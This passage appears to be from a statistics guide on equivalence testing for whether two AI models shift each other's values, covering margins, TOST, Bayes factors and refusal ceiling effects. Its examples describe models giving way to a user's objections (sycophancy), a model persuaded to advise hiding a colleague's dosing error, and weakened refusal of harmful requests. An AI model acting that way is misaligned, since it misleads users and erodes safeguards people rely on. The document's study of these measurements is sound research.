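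For A, the convention of 0.2 standard deviations gives different margins depending on which standard deviation the team uses. The changes across the 200 dilemmas have a standard deviation of 20 points, which gives a margin of four. But nearly all of that variation is chance. If A answered each dilemma 100 times instead of ten, the standard deviation would fall to about 6.5 and the margin to 1.3. If the team instead used the spread in A's tendency to favour honesty from one dilemma to another, which is 30 points, the margin would be six. Lakens's chapter recommends setting margins in the original units, and notes that standardized margins also bias the test because researchers have to convert them using the observed standard deviation.

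Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, relied partly on this convention. They asked ten professional translators to score English-to-Korean translations from 0 to 100. Some documents came from a single translation system, while others combined passages from several systems and so changed style partway through. The researchers wanted to show that the average scores for the two kinds of document differed by less than three points. They justified this margin by noting that three points was about 0.2 standard deviations and smaller than the usual disagreement between raters.

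Disagreement between raters and variation between two tests of the same model both reflect how precise the measurement is. If the team tested A twice with no contact in between, the two averages would differ by up to 2.8 points in 95 per cent of cases. With that much variation, the study can't support a margin of one point, but this doesn't mean a one-point change is harmless. If the team based its margin on noise, it could widen the margin by testing carelessly.

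Whether three points is small also depends on how the scores are used. Kim and colleagues' ten sets of translations, nine by machine systems and one by people, had average scores from 77.9 to 92.0 on the coherent documents. When the sets are ranked by score, eight of the nine gaps between neighbours are smaller than three points. A three-point change that affected only some systems could reorder most of the list, so the researchers sensibly tested the rankings separately.

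The additional results for margins of five and seven points add nothing, because any difference within three points is also within five. A smaller margin would have been more informative. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the paired difference ran from −2.05 to +0.04, so the result would have held with a margin of 2.1 points but not with a margin of 2 points.

In another check, Kim and colleagues showed readers matched passages and asked which was the work of a single translator. The readers chose the coherent one 87.3 per cent of the time, yet the difference had almost no effect on the scores. This should worry anyone who wants to apply the same reasoning to values, because a margin in score points is only meaningful if the score responds to the change people care about. Neither 0.2 standard deviations nor disagreement between raters can show that a score responds to changes in honesty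 and kindness.

### Percentage points or log-odds

The choice between percentage points and log-odds hardly matters for scores near the middle of the scale. A three-point fall from 70 per cent changes the log-odds by 0.14, and a three-point rise from B's 40 per cent changes them by 0.12. Near the ends of the scale, the two units give very different margins.

| Starting score | Change in log-odds after a three-point fall | Fall in points that changes the log-odds by 0.14 |
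|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.12 | 3.5 |
| 70% | 0.14 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 1.3 |
| 98% | 0.95 | 0.3 |

Percentage points measure how many answers change, which is usually what a user or an editor cares about. Log-odds are better for comparing how strongly B influenced A on dilemmas with different starting scores, and for showing proportional changes in how often a rare answer appears.

A margin set as a percentage of the starting score is a poor compromise. Lakens's chapter cites a study that used patients' judgements to set the smallest important improvement on a depression questionnaire at 17.5 per cent of the starting score. For A, which starts at 70 per cent for honesty, that margin would be about 12 points. But the team could just as well have scored A on kindness, where it starts at 30 per cent, and the margin would be about five points for the same behaviour. A margin set in log-odds is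 the same whichever value the team scores.

### Separate margins

A and B don't need the same margin. If A advises patients and B helps novelists with dialogue, a three-point change in A may be more serious than the same change in B. Upward and downward changes can also have different margins, as they did in the mood study. A claim of stalemate then requires each model to stay inside its own margins. The team has to set all of them before it sees the data, because otherwise it could widen any margin that a model exceeded. If the models have no particular use, a margin of three points in either direction is defensible for both, because it is a tenth of the gap.

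Rare but severe choices need their own margin. Suppose that after meeting B, A becomes more likely to advise a nurse to keep quiet about a colleague's dosing error to spare the colleague's feelings. If the rate of such advice rises from one to five in every 1,000 answers, A's score falls by only 0.4 points, well within any margin considered so far, but A gives 4,000 more such answers in every million.

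Kim and colleagues' second margin shows how a total can hide this. They treated a difference of half an error per passage as negligible because translators marked an average of about 2.3 errors per passage. Only about 0.55 of those were major, so an extra half-error would nearly double the major errors if all the new errors were major. Kim and colleagues also counted major errors separately and found no increase, but the margin alone would not have ruled one out.

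For severe choices, the margin should be a maximum rate or a maximum increase, and it needs to apply in only one direction. The team would also need more data. Most dilemmas offer no opportunity for such advice, but even if they all did, the example's 2,000 answers per test would contain about two cases at the lower rate and ten at the higher one.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose each exchange with B lowers A's score by one point. This is within the three-point margin, so a study of single exchanges could correctly report that A's score did not change by an amount that matters. But if the changes persist and add up, A's score will fall from 70 to 50 after 20 exchanges.

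For this to happen, each change has to survive until the next exchange, in A's context, memory or weights. In the example so far, nothing carries over between exchanges. Later exchanges also have to shift A's view as much as the first one did, even though A has less left to concede to B. And nothing that happens between exchanges, such as work with other users or a deleted memory, can restore A's original view.

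If each exchange moves A by d points and a share r of the accumulated change survives until the next one, the total after n exchanges is

d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

When r is 1, so that nothing fades, the total is simply d × n.

| What happens over 20 exchanges that each begin with a one-point effect | Total change (points) |
|---|---|
| Every change persists and adds | 20.0 |
| Each exchange closes a thirtieth of the remaining distance to B's starting score | 14.8 |
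| A tenth of the accumulated change fades between exchanges | 8.8 |
| Half fades between exchanges | 2.0 |
| A starts afresh each time | 1.0 |

With d at one point, A's accumulated change levels off at three points if a third of it fades between exchanges, and lower if more fades. A little evidence on how much might fade comes from the Among Us experiment, where about a third of the agents that accepted the moral argument later lapsed. The comparison is loose, because the share of agents that lapse isn't the same as the share of one agent's change that fades, and the experiment involved one argument rather than a series.

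Anyone who argues that a small change matters because it accumulates should have to show that it accumulates. *Not all effects are indispensable* warns that psychologists, having learned not to dismiss small effects automatically, may now accept them all as important. Of 48 articles that cited one influential defence of small effects, 31 did so to justify the importance of an effect, and none considered arguments against it. A team that claims a lasting stalemate also needs evidence about accumulation, because a study of single exchanges doesn't test it.

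The direct test is to put A and B through 20 exchanges in a row, giving A whatever memory it would have when deployed. After the first, fifth, tenth and twentieth exchanges, the team copies A with its context and memory, gives the copy dilemmas that the models haven't discussed, and then discards it. Testing a copy keeps the test from influencing A. A control group has no contact with B and goes through 20 sessions of neutral text instead. Another group has five exchanges with B followed by 15 neutral sessions, which shows how much of an early change fades.

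The three-point margin would then apply to the total change over 20 exchanges. Guaranteeing the same limit from single exchanges would take far more data. If every change might persist and add up, each exchange could contribute at most 0.15 points, and detecting a change that small would take about 140,000 dilemmas.

Another drawback of repeated exchanges is that all the answers following one series of 20 exchanges share its history. If these answers are as closely related as those in the earlier long-conversation example, a test using 40 series with five dilemmas each could detect a total change as small as about 5.3 points. It could reveal a 20-point fall, but couldn't show that A changed by no more than three points.

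## Testing that a change is close enough to zero

Suppose the team goes back to single exchanges, with 200 dilemmas and a three-point margin for each model. After the exchanges, A scores 1.2 points higher than a copy of A that had no contact with B, and B scores 0.4 points lower than its own no-contact copy. Neither difference is significant (p = 0.40 and 0.78), but that alone doesn't show that neither model changed. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the model changed by at least the margin, and the team needs enough data to reject it.

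### Two one-sided tests

Statisticians call the usual procedure two one-sided tests, or TOST. Patra and Jha trace it to a 1987 paper by Donald Schuirmann, who was working on how to show that two preparations of a drug deliver the same amount to the body. They also cite a 2017 tutorial by Daniël Lakens as a practical route to claims that an effect is negligible. The steps are:

1. Fix the margin before seeing the data.
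2. Test whether the true change is above the lower end of the margin (−3), by dividing the distance from −3 to the observed change by the standard error.
3. Test whether the true change is below the upper end (+3) in the same way.
4. Conclude that the change is equivalent to zero only if both distances exceed 1.645 standard errors.

If the true change were exactly −3 or +3, chance would produce a distance that large from that bound only 5 per cent of the time. The procedure's p-value is the larger of the two tests' p-values.

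Each difference here compares two sets of answers to the same 200 dilemmas, so its standard error is 1.41 points, as before.

| Model and margin | Standard errors from lower end | Standard errors from upper end | Larger p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 3 points | 2.97 | 1.27 | 0.10 | Undecided |
| B, 3 points | 1.84 | 2.40 | 0.03 | Equivalent |
| A, 5 points | 4.38 | 2.69 | 0.004 | Equivalent |
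| B, 5 points | 3.25 | 3.82 | 0.0006 | Equivalent |

The team can get the same answers from a 90 per cent confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the observed change. A model passes if its whole interval lies inside the margin. A's interval runs from −1.1 to 3.5 and B's from −2.7 to 1.9. With a three-point margin, B passes but A doesn't, so the team has not established a stalemate. Both pass with a five-point margin.

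Using a 90 per cent interval instead of the customary 95 per cent still keeps the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence at 5 per cent. A true change can't be both three points up and three points down, so only one of the two tests can go wrong in any study.

### Four verdicts

An equivalence test doesn't replace the ordinary test, and a team can run both. The table shows the possible results with a three-point margin.

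| Verdict | Significantly different from zero? | Inside the margin? | Example | 95% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Yes | Not shown | Fall of 5 points, 200 dilemmas | −7.8 to −2.2 | −7.3 to −2.7 |
| Equivalent | No | Yes | B | −3.2 to 2.4 | −2.7 to 1.9 |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Fall of 1.2 points, 2,000 dilemmas | −2.1 to −0.3 | −1.9 to −0.5 |
| Undecided | No | Not shown | A | −1.6 to 4.0 | −1.1 to 3.5 |

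If a change is both significant and equivalent to zero, the model changed, but by too little to matter. A team with 200 dilemmas could never get this result, because a change would have to exceed 2.77 points to be significant and be below 0.67 to be equivalent. The two ranges begin to overlap at about 580 dilemmas.

"Changed" doesn't mean that the model changed by more than the margin. In the example, the 90 per cent interval includes falls of less than three points. The whole interval would have to lie beyond the margin to show that a model moved by an amount that matters.

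*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) reports three of these verdicts. It examines SycEval, a benchmark in which a scripted user objects to a model's answer and researchers count how often the model gives way. The objection ends with an instruction to answer concisely, which Gupta and colleagues moved, word for word, to the original question. Llama-3.1-8B then gave way 5.1 points less often (p = 0.0025), so its behavior changed. Qwen3-4B gave way 0.7 points more often. The equivalence test, with 196 questions and a margin of 4.5 points fixed beforehand, gave p = 0.0415, which makes this the paper's one confirmed null result.

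Those figures imply a 90 per cent interval from roughly −2.9 to +4.3 points. That rules out a fall as large as Llama's, but the test would not have shown equivalence with a margin of four points. The result also applies to only one version of the objection. When the user also named an answer, moving the instruction lowered Qwen3-4B's rate by 4.8 points. That change was not significant (p = 0.26), but the estimate is too large to count as equivalent to zero.

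On a multiple-choice version with 36 questions, a similar change lowered Qwen3-4B's rate by 7.8 points. Gupta and colleagues used a margin of 15.2 points because they had fewer questions, and rightly called the result unresolved. On the same questions, Qwen2.5-3B's rate rose by 19 points, which they labelled "not equivalent to zero". But the p-value of 0.046 suggests an interval that extends down to about three points, so the true change could still have been inside the 4.5-point margin.

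### Why both models have to pass

A stalemate requires that neither model moved, so the team has to reject the possibility that at least one changed by three points or more. If A actually rose by three points, it has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing its test and allowing the team to wrongly declare a stalemate. Requiring B to pass as well cannot make this error more likely. The team can therefore test each model at the usual 5 per cent level without correcting for running two tests.

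A team needs to correct for multiple tests when one success among them would be enough to support its claim. If the team tested 20 pairs, and one model in each pair had moved by three points, it could have up to a 64 per cent chance of wrongly finding a stalemate in at least one pair.

The two models' changes need to be tested separately, because averaging them can hide a change in one. The average of +1.2 and −0.4 is 0.4. If the two estimates are independent, the 90 per cent interval for the average runs from −1.2 to 2.0, which is inside the three-point margin. The team would declare a stalemate even though A could have risen by 3.5 points.

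The requirement that both pass makes a stalemate expensive to establish. The chance that one model passes, if its true change is zero, is

power = 2 × Φ(margin / standard error − 1.645) − 1

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from its mean. If the two tests are independent, the chance that both models pass is the square of this.

| Dilemmas | Chance that one model passes | Chance that both pass |
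|---|---|---|
| 200 | 37% | 13% |
| 381 | 80% | 64% |
| 474 | 89% | 80% |

With 200 dilemmas and a three-point margin, the team would usually fail to establish a stalemate even if neither model had changed. A five-point margin would have given both models an 89 per cent chance of passing. The tests may not be independent, because both models' answers come from the same exchanges. If each model has an 80 per cent chance of passing, the chance that both pass could be from 60 to 80 per cent.

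These figures are also optimistic because they are calculated for true changes of exactly zero. If A's true change were one point, which is well within the margin, its chance of passing with 381 dilemmas would fall to 61 per cent. Raising that chance back to 80 per cent would take about 620 dilemmas.

If a team narrowly fails and keeps adding dilemmas until the interval fits, the error rate rises, because each new look at the data is another chance to pass by luck. Patra and Jha simulated the equivalent practice with ordinary significance tests, checking the results up to 100 times and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05. Of the simulated studies with no real effect, 37.6 per cent produced a false alarm. A team that wants to check results as it collects data needs a method designed for repeated looks.

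### Equivalence from three runs

Many test items don't help if the analysis treats only a few runs as its observations. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested 12 models on puzzles that require a long series of exact steps and asked, among other things, whether a prompt that encouraged longer reasoning would help. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.2 points, with p above 0.35, and they described the results as consistent with equivalence within five points.

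They used up to 5,000 puzzles per condition but ran each condition three times, and their summary statistics treat each run as one observation. They report standard deviations because resampling three values can't give a useful confidence interval. Three random draws with replacement will all pick the lowest run 1 time in 27, or 3.7 per cent of the time. The lower end of a 95 per cent interval is the point below which 2.5 per cent of resamples fall, so it would be the lowest run itself.

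With only three runs per condition, it is uncertain how much runs vary, so a 90 per cent interval has to extend 2.13 standard errors on each side instead of 1.645, treating the runs as independent. The published figures then give upper limits between 3.0 and 4.7 points. All 12 models would pass with a five-point margin, but none would pass with a three-point margin. Comparing the two prompts puzzle by puzzle would use far more of the data.

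Five points is a wide margin for these models, whose accuracy without the prompt ranged from 17 to 42 per cent. When Guo and colleagues told the models how many steps the best solution needed, accuracy rose by 3.6 to 6.9 points, so some of those gains also fall within the margin.

Accuracy also rose in all 12 models. If the prompt had no effect and the models' errors were independent, all 12 would move in the same direction in only one of every 2,048 studies. The models probably shared many of the same puzzles, so the real odds are less extreme. Still, the most likely verdict for the group is "both", a real improvement of about one point.

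### Reporting the tightest margin

A team can report the smallest margin its data would support instead of testing a fixed one. This margin is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90 per cent interval, which is 3.5 points for A and 2.7 for B. Readers can then apply their own margins.

Ferrara (2026) took this approach in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, a study of whether models notice changes to their own processing. He altered the internal activity of open-weight models while they worked on a benchmark question and asked them whether anything had changed. In sham runs, he asked the same thing without altering anything. He measured how often a model's report ranked an altered run above a sham run, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

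Across 11,216 pairs of runs, the result was about 50.07 per cent. The tightest margin the data supported at the 5 per cent level was 0.11 percentage points; a margin of 0.10 failed (p = 0.081). Ferrara argues that an advantage of about one extra correct ranking in a thousand would be useless for monitoring a model. For d′, a related measure of discrimination, the 95 per cent interval was 0.0017 to 0.0062, which excludes zero. This is another case of "both", in which a very large study finds a difference too small to matter.

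As a positive control, the study also tested a model that Ferrara had trained to report such alterations. The model correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, so the method could detect correct reports.

The tight bound covers only random error. Some models gave answers that the software could not read, and Ferrara left those pairs out. When he counted unreadable answers as reports of no change instead, the estimate of d′ went from +0.0039 to −0.1217, a shift about 28 times the width of the original estimate's confidence interval. He concludes that the estimate can't be read as evidence of detection. The shift is equally a reason to be cautious about the bound of 0.11 points.

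The bound also comes from pooling two of the eight models the study tested. One of them, Mistral-7B, scored 50.11 per cent on its own. That estimate is already at the bound, so testing Mistral separately would have needed a wider margin. For a pair of models, the safe choice is to report a bound for each.

Every study supports some margin, so reporting the tightest one isn't the same as passing a test. Zhang and Yang (2026) make this distinction in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, which studies what happens when researchers replace a model that scores research proposals with a newer version. For results near zero, they report the tightest margins but call them exclusion bounds. An exclusion bound rules out larger effects but doesn't show that the remaining ones are negligible, because nobody decided beforehand what would count as negligible.

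One of their results shows why the wording matters. They tested whether giving the old and new judges a short list of each proposal's known defects would bring their scores closer together. In an exploratory analysis of 55 comparisons, the correct list narrowed the gap by 0.21 standard deviations more than a mismatched list did. A replication with 33 proposals and another family of models found an effect of −0.08, with an exclusion bound of 0.43.

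Zhang and Yang call the replication a null result in their main text and say it killed the original finding. But in an appendix, they say it should count as inconclusive because its bound is so wide. The appendix is right, because the replication's 95 per cent interval of −0.49 to +0.33 includes the original effect of 0.21.

### Equivalent averages with opposite changes

Even a narrow interval around zero describes only the average change. In the earlier example, where rises of 20 points on half the dilemmas cancel falls of 20 on the rest, A could pass the equivalence test despite changing on every dilemma. With 474 dilemmas, the 90 per cent interval would extend only 2.1 points to either side of the average.

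Zhang and Yang found such a pattern when they replaced Gemma 3 with Gemma 4 as the judge. On average, Gemma 4 was 0.11 standard deviations stricter, and a margin of 0.25 would have been wide enough to call the two versions equivalent. But Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest. The thirds were based on human reviewers' scores, so the pattern didn't come from sorting proposals by the judges' own errors.

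Each judge also scored the proposals a second time, which works like a no-contact control. Switching from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 changed 39 per cent of the proposals in the top 30 per cent. This was 35 percentage points more than the average turnover when the same version scored the proposals twice.

The confirmed null for Qwen3-4B may also be an average of opposite changes. When Gupta and colleagues moved the instruction, the model became four points less likely to abandon a correct answer. Its overall rate of giving way still rose by 0.7 points, so it must have given way more often on questions it had first got wrong. Both changes could be noise, but the average would look the same if they were real.

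Estimates with opposite signs are often noise. In one of Ferrara's smaller experiments, the pooled d′ was zero, although Mistral-7B scored 0.37 and two other models had negative scores of similar size. Mistral's score came from only 74 pairs of runs. In the larger experiment, where it had 3,646 pairs, it scored 0.02.

To look for hidden changes in A, the team can compare how widely its changes vary with how widely they vary in the no-contact control. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is convenient for this because independent sources of variation add up:

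hidden variance = variance of A's changes after meeting B − variance of changes in the no-contact control

In the example with opposite changes, where the standard deviations are about 28 and 20 points, the difference between the variances is 28² − 20², or about 400, whose square root gives back the 20 points. A test can use the ratio of the two variances, which here is 2. If B had no effect on any dilemma, the ratio would exceed about 1.26 in only 5 per cent of studies with 200 dilemmas in each group. This cut-off assumes that the changes are roughly normally distributed. If they aren't, the team can randomly swap the "contact" and "no contact" labels within each dilemma and recalculate the ratio, repeat this thousands of times, and see how often the result is at least as large as the real ratio.

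A ratio below the cut-off doesn't rule out hidden changes, for the same reason that a non-significant average doesn't show a stalemate. Even if the two measured variances were identical, the true ratio could be as high as 1.26, which would allow a hidden variance of about 105, or changes of about 10 points on a typical dilemma. The team could then rule out opposite changes of 20 points, but not of eight.

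More answers per dilemma help most here. Raising the number of answers to each dilemma in each test from ten to 100 lowers the limit from about 10 points to about three. Spreading the same 20,000 answers over 2,000 dilemmas would lower it only to between five and six. For estimating an average, adding dilemmas helps more, so a team that needs both results has to compromise.

The team can also run the two one-sided tests on changes scored as toward or away from B's position. That would catch a model that followed B in both directions, though not one whose changes were unrelated to B's position.

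### Bayes factors

Some researchers prefer to compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor is the probability of the observed result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no change means the result is five times as probable if A didn't change as it is if A did.

The hypothesis that A changed doesn't predict anything until someone says how large the change might be. The usual way is to give the possible changes a prior distribution. If this is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation τ, the observed change is x and its standard error is s, then

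Bayes factor for no change = √((s² + τ²) / s²) × exp(−(x² / 2) × (1/s² − 1/(s² + τ²)))

| Standard deviation of expected changes (τ) | Bayes factor for A | Bayes factor for B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 10 points | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| 30 points | 15 | 20 |

The same data can look like almost no evidence or strong evidence that A did not change, depending on the prior. A wide prior gives large changes a lot of probability, so a result near zero counts heavily against it. The evidence for no change is then mostly evidence against large changes, and little evidence against small ones.

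This affects how to read the Bayes factor of 11.89 that Gupta and colleagues report alongside their equivalence test for Qwen3-4B. The value matches a common default prior under which half of all real effects are larger than 0.7 standard deviations, or about 22 points in their data. If they had expected effects of around five points, like the one they found in Llama, the Bayes factor would have been only about 2.4. The equivalence test supports their claim more strongly because its result doesn't depend on how large they expected an effect to be.

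They also tested whether naming an answer in an objection mattered when the objection already contained a fabricated argument and citation for one. With only 28 usable questions, the estimated effect was 4.3 points and the Bayes factor was 3.95, which they describe as favouring the null. But with so few questions, that estimate can't exclude effects well beyond 4.5 points, the margin they used for Qwen3-4B.

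A's result shows the same disagreement. With a prior of 10 points, the Bayes factor favours no change by five to one, while the equivalence test with a three-point margin is inconclusive. The two methods can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose the team used 20,000 dilemmas and found that A had risen by 0.6 points. The 90 per cent interval, from 0.4 to 0.8, would be well inside the margin, but with the same prior the Bayes factor would favour a change by more than 100 to one.

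These results don't contradict each other, because this Bayes factor assesses whether the change is exactly zero and the equivalence test assesses whether it is inside the margin. A claim of stalemate only requires the change to be inside the margin.

A Bayes factor can also disagree with an ordinary significance test. Patra and Jha cite a 1957 paper in which Dennis Lindley showed that, as a sample grows, the Bayes factor can come to favour no effect even if the p-value stays the same. If A had risen by only 0.31 points on the 20,000 dilemmas, the change would be significant (p = 0.03), yet the Bayes factor would favour no change by about six to one.

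### The region of practical equivalence

Another Bayesian method uses the margin directly. The team starts with a prior distribution for A's change and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of any range of changes. The region of practical equivalence, or ROPE, is the range of changes the team considers negligible, here −3 to +3 points.

With a flat prior, which treats all changes as equally likely beforehand, the probability that A changed by less than three points is 90 per cent, and the probability that B did is 96 per cent. If the models' changes are independent, the probability that both stayed inside the margin is about 86 per cent. Many readers will find these probabilities easier to use than a p-value.

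The result also depends on the decision rule. The psychologist John Kruschke proposed accepting a change as negligible only if the 95 per cent most probable values all lie inside the region. With a flat prior, this range for B is −3.2 to 2.4, so B would fail. B passed the equivalence test on the same data because that test uses a 90 per cent interval.

A different prior can also reverse the verdict. Suppose the team expects A to change very little and uses a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A's 95 per cent range then becomes −1.4 to 2.7, and A passes. But this prior gives a 95 per cent probability, before any testing, that A changed by less than three points. Anyone who expects B to influence A has no reason to accept that prior, so the team should also report the result under a prior that allows for larger changes.

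## Refusal training and ceiling effects

A's score of 70 per cent leaves room for B to move it in either direction. But developers train models to refuse some requests, and the refusal rate on those can start so close to 100 per cent that even a large change in the model's tendency to refuse barely alters it. The result can then easily pass an equivalence test even though the model has changed a good deal.

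### How refusal becomes near-certain

Developers often teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. Training adjusts the weights to reduce −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the example refusal. This quantity keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training keeps raising p even after the model refuses nearly every time. Raising the refusal rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds 2.3 to the log-odds, about as much as raising it from 90 to 99 per cent, but changes far fewer answers.

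Suppose the team asks A to forge a doctor's note for a struggling friend. A refuses such requests 99.3 per cent of the time, a log-odds of 5. B argues that kindness justifies helping. This lowers A's log-odds by one unit, so A now refuses 98.2 per cent of the time. If A had started by refusing half the time, the same one-unit drop would have lowered its refusal rate to 27 per cent.

To find how many answers a study needs to detect such a fall with 80 per cent power, the team can use

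n = 2.8² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the refusal rates without and with contact, and n is the number of independent answers in each condition.

| Refusal rate without contact | Rate after a fall of one log-odds unit | Fall (points) | Answers needed per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26.9% | 23.1 | 66 |
| 90% | 76.8% | 13.2 | 121 |
| 99.3% | 98.2% | 1.1 | 1,500 |
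| 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.2 | 9,900 |

The fall from 99.3 per cent is about 20 times smaller than the fall from 50 per cent, so detecting it would take about 400 times as many answers if the variance were the same. But answers near the ceiling have about an eighteenth of the variance, so the team needs only about 23 times as many.

### Passing an equivalence test at the ceiling

The lower variance helps a team that is looking for a change. It misleads a team that wants to show there was none.

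Suppose the team collects 500 answers per condition and uses a margin of five points. On average, A complies with the request about three times in 500 without contact and about nine times after meeting B. The observed fall in A's refusal rate is 1.1 points, with a standard error of 0.7 and a 90 per cent confidence interval from −2.3 to 0.0. Because the fall is not significant (p is about 0.1) and the interval is well inside the margin, the team would conclude that the conditions are equivalent, even though the odds that A complies are 2.7 times as high after meeting B.

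The observed fall in the refusal rate lies more than five standard errors from the edge of the margin, and the equivalence test gives a p-value of roughly one in 70 million. This is strong evidence that the rate fell by less than five points, but no evidence that B had little influence on A.

With the same 500 answers per condition, a request that A refuses half the time could not pass the test. Even if the observed change were exactly zero, the 90 per cent interval would extend 5.2 points on either side. For a request that A refuses 99.3 per cent of the time, it would extend only 0.8 points. The team's best evidence of stability would therefore come from the requests least able to show a change. If A's refusal rate fell from 99.3 to 96.5 per cent, A would be complying more than five times as often, and the request would still pass nearly four times in five.

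The problem is worst when A refuses every time in both conditions. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, as if the team had measured the refusal rate perfectly. The rule of three is a better guide: an event that never occurs in n independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n. For 500 refusals in 500 answers, that is 0.6 per cent. A could have gone from complying once in 10,000 requests to complying 60 times in 10,000 without the team seeing a single case.

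Setting the margin in log-odds removes the illusion but requires a lot of data. For an 80 per cent chance of showing that the log-odds changed by less than one unit, when they haven't changed at all, the team needs about 70 answers per condition at a refusal rate of 50 per cent and about 2,600 at 99.3 per cent. At A's score of 70 per cent, the three-point margin equals 0.14 log-odds, and using a margin that strict at 99.3 per cent would take about 130,000 answers per condition.

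### Two studies in which refusal hardly changed

Training can change a model greatly while its refusal rate stays near the ceiling. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten open-weight models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They wrote each set of about 343 reactions to reflect one belief about oneself, such as being incapable or capable. They use "belief" to mean a pattern of responses and make no claim about experience.

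The training affected tasks unrelated to late buses. In three of the models, the researchers asked the "incapable" and "capable" versions factual questions with and without an "I don't know" option. On questions that both versions answered correctly without the option, the incapable version chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the capable version. Versions trained on the belief that they were worthless were also 7 to 15 points less likely to state a need of their own than versions trained on the belief that they were worthy.

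Wu and colleagues gave the same three models 313 harmful requests under 14 conditions, including the untrained model, a version for each of six beliefs and a version trained on neutral replies. Refusal rates were between 94 and 100 per cent in every condition, and the researchers conclude that the beliefs did not make the models more willing to comply.

The refusal test could have missed a fairly large effect. The models always produced their most probable next word, which can hide even a large fall in the probability of refusing. The gap between refusal rates of 94 and 100 per cent is also wider than it looks, because a model complies with about 19 of the 313 requests at the lower rate and none at the higher. If both figures came from the same model, that would be a clear change. The study's equivalence tests use a five-point margin, and a rise in compliance from 1 to 3 per cent would fall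 within it.

The beliefs may have had no bearing on refusal. Someone who feels incapable has no obvious reason to help with a crime, and the theory behind the study, Beck's cognitive model of depression, doesn't predict that they would. The beliefs also had no clear effect on how far the models conformed to a user's wrong answer, which the researchers scored as a margin between answers instead of a rate near 100 per cent.

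A separate test for harmful or hostile answers could better support a null result. The untrained model gave no such answers in 800, and each belief-trained version gave at most one. Three models already known to misbehave gave them 8.9 to 17.4 per cent of the time, so the test could detect a change. Wu and colleagues list no comparable control for refusal, so their data can't show whether the beliefs had no effect on refusal or weakened it undetected. Borderline requests that the untrained models refuse about half the time would help to separate the two possibilities.

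Another of their results shows why starting rates matter. When a user disagreed with an answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave way 11 to 47 points more often after training on a negative belief than after training on its positive counterpart. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the difference was about one point at most. These two models may have been unaffected, or they may have given way almost always or almost never under every belief, which would also produce small differences.

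*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) also had trouble with a measure that hardly varied. The researchers trained models to predict how their own replies would change if part of the prompt were missing. In two tasks, the replies varied enough for the models to learn from. In a third, the removable part was a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message, that described the user as, for example, an assistant in a children's homework programme. A judge model classified each reply as a refusal or compliance.

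The system prompt turned a reply into a refusal only in "extremely rare" cases, and the trained model never learned to predict them. Guo and colleagues attribute the rarity to safety training, which makes refusal very stable across system prompts. They also point out that if a model refuses almost all harmful requests, the correct prediction is nearly always that the refusal would not change, so the model can score well by repeating that prediction without learning anything about itself.

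Neither observation shows that the system prompts had no influence. A reply can turn into a refusal only if the model would otherwise have complied, so the rarity of such cases is evidence about the requests the model was willing to answer more than about those it refused. A sentence about the user's job may also be too weak a reason to refuse a harmless request. And when replies are recorded only as "refused" or "complied", a system prompt can make either answer more or less likely without changing what is recorded.

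*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that three older, fairly small models represent how harmful a request is separately from whether to refuse it. If A is similar, B could change how harmful A considers a request while A still refuses it.

### Refusals as missing answers

Refusal causes a different problem when the team wants A's opinion. Suppose B persuades A on 40 of the 200 dilemmas. If A answered those 40, it would favour honesty on 20 per cent of them, down from 70. But A declines to take a side on them and answers the other 160 as before.

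| Treatment of the 40 refused dilemmas | A's second score | Apparent change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The answers A would have given | 60% | −10 |
| Drop them | 70% | 0 |
| Score them as neutral (50%) | 66% | −4 |
| Count them all as kindness | 56% | −14 |
| Count them all as honesty | 76% | +6 |

Dropping the refusals makes a ten-point fall look flat. Scoring them as neutral reduces the fall to four points, which could pass as no change under a five-point margin if the team had enough data.

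Neutral scoring hides more change if A refuses most of the time from the start. Suppose A declines 95 per cent of the time in both tests, and when it does answer, its support for honesty falls from 70 to 40 per cent. With refusals scored at 50, A's overall score falls from 51 to 49.5, so a 30-point drop in the views A expresses shows up as a drop of only 1.5 points. If A refused every time, it would score 50 in both tests whatever B said.

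A refusal also differs from a neutral answer, because a model that weighs honesty and kindness equally has a view, while one that declines to answer may have any view or none. *Survey Transfer Learning* (2025) raises a similar doubt about people who answer "neither agree nor disagree". It treats those answers as missing not at random, the statistician Donald Rubin's term, because choosing one depends on things the researchers haven't measured. Similarly, whether A answers may depend on what it would have said.

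When a model refuses to answer, researchers sometimes drop the whole question instead of the single answer. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models' values with those of Europeans, excludes from its main analysis any question that at least one model refused completely. One such question asked where the respondent stood between left and right, and another asked how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work. People also declined to answer these two questions more often than any others. This rule removes some of the most contested questions, where models with different values have the most to disagree about.

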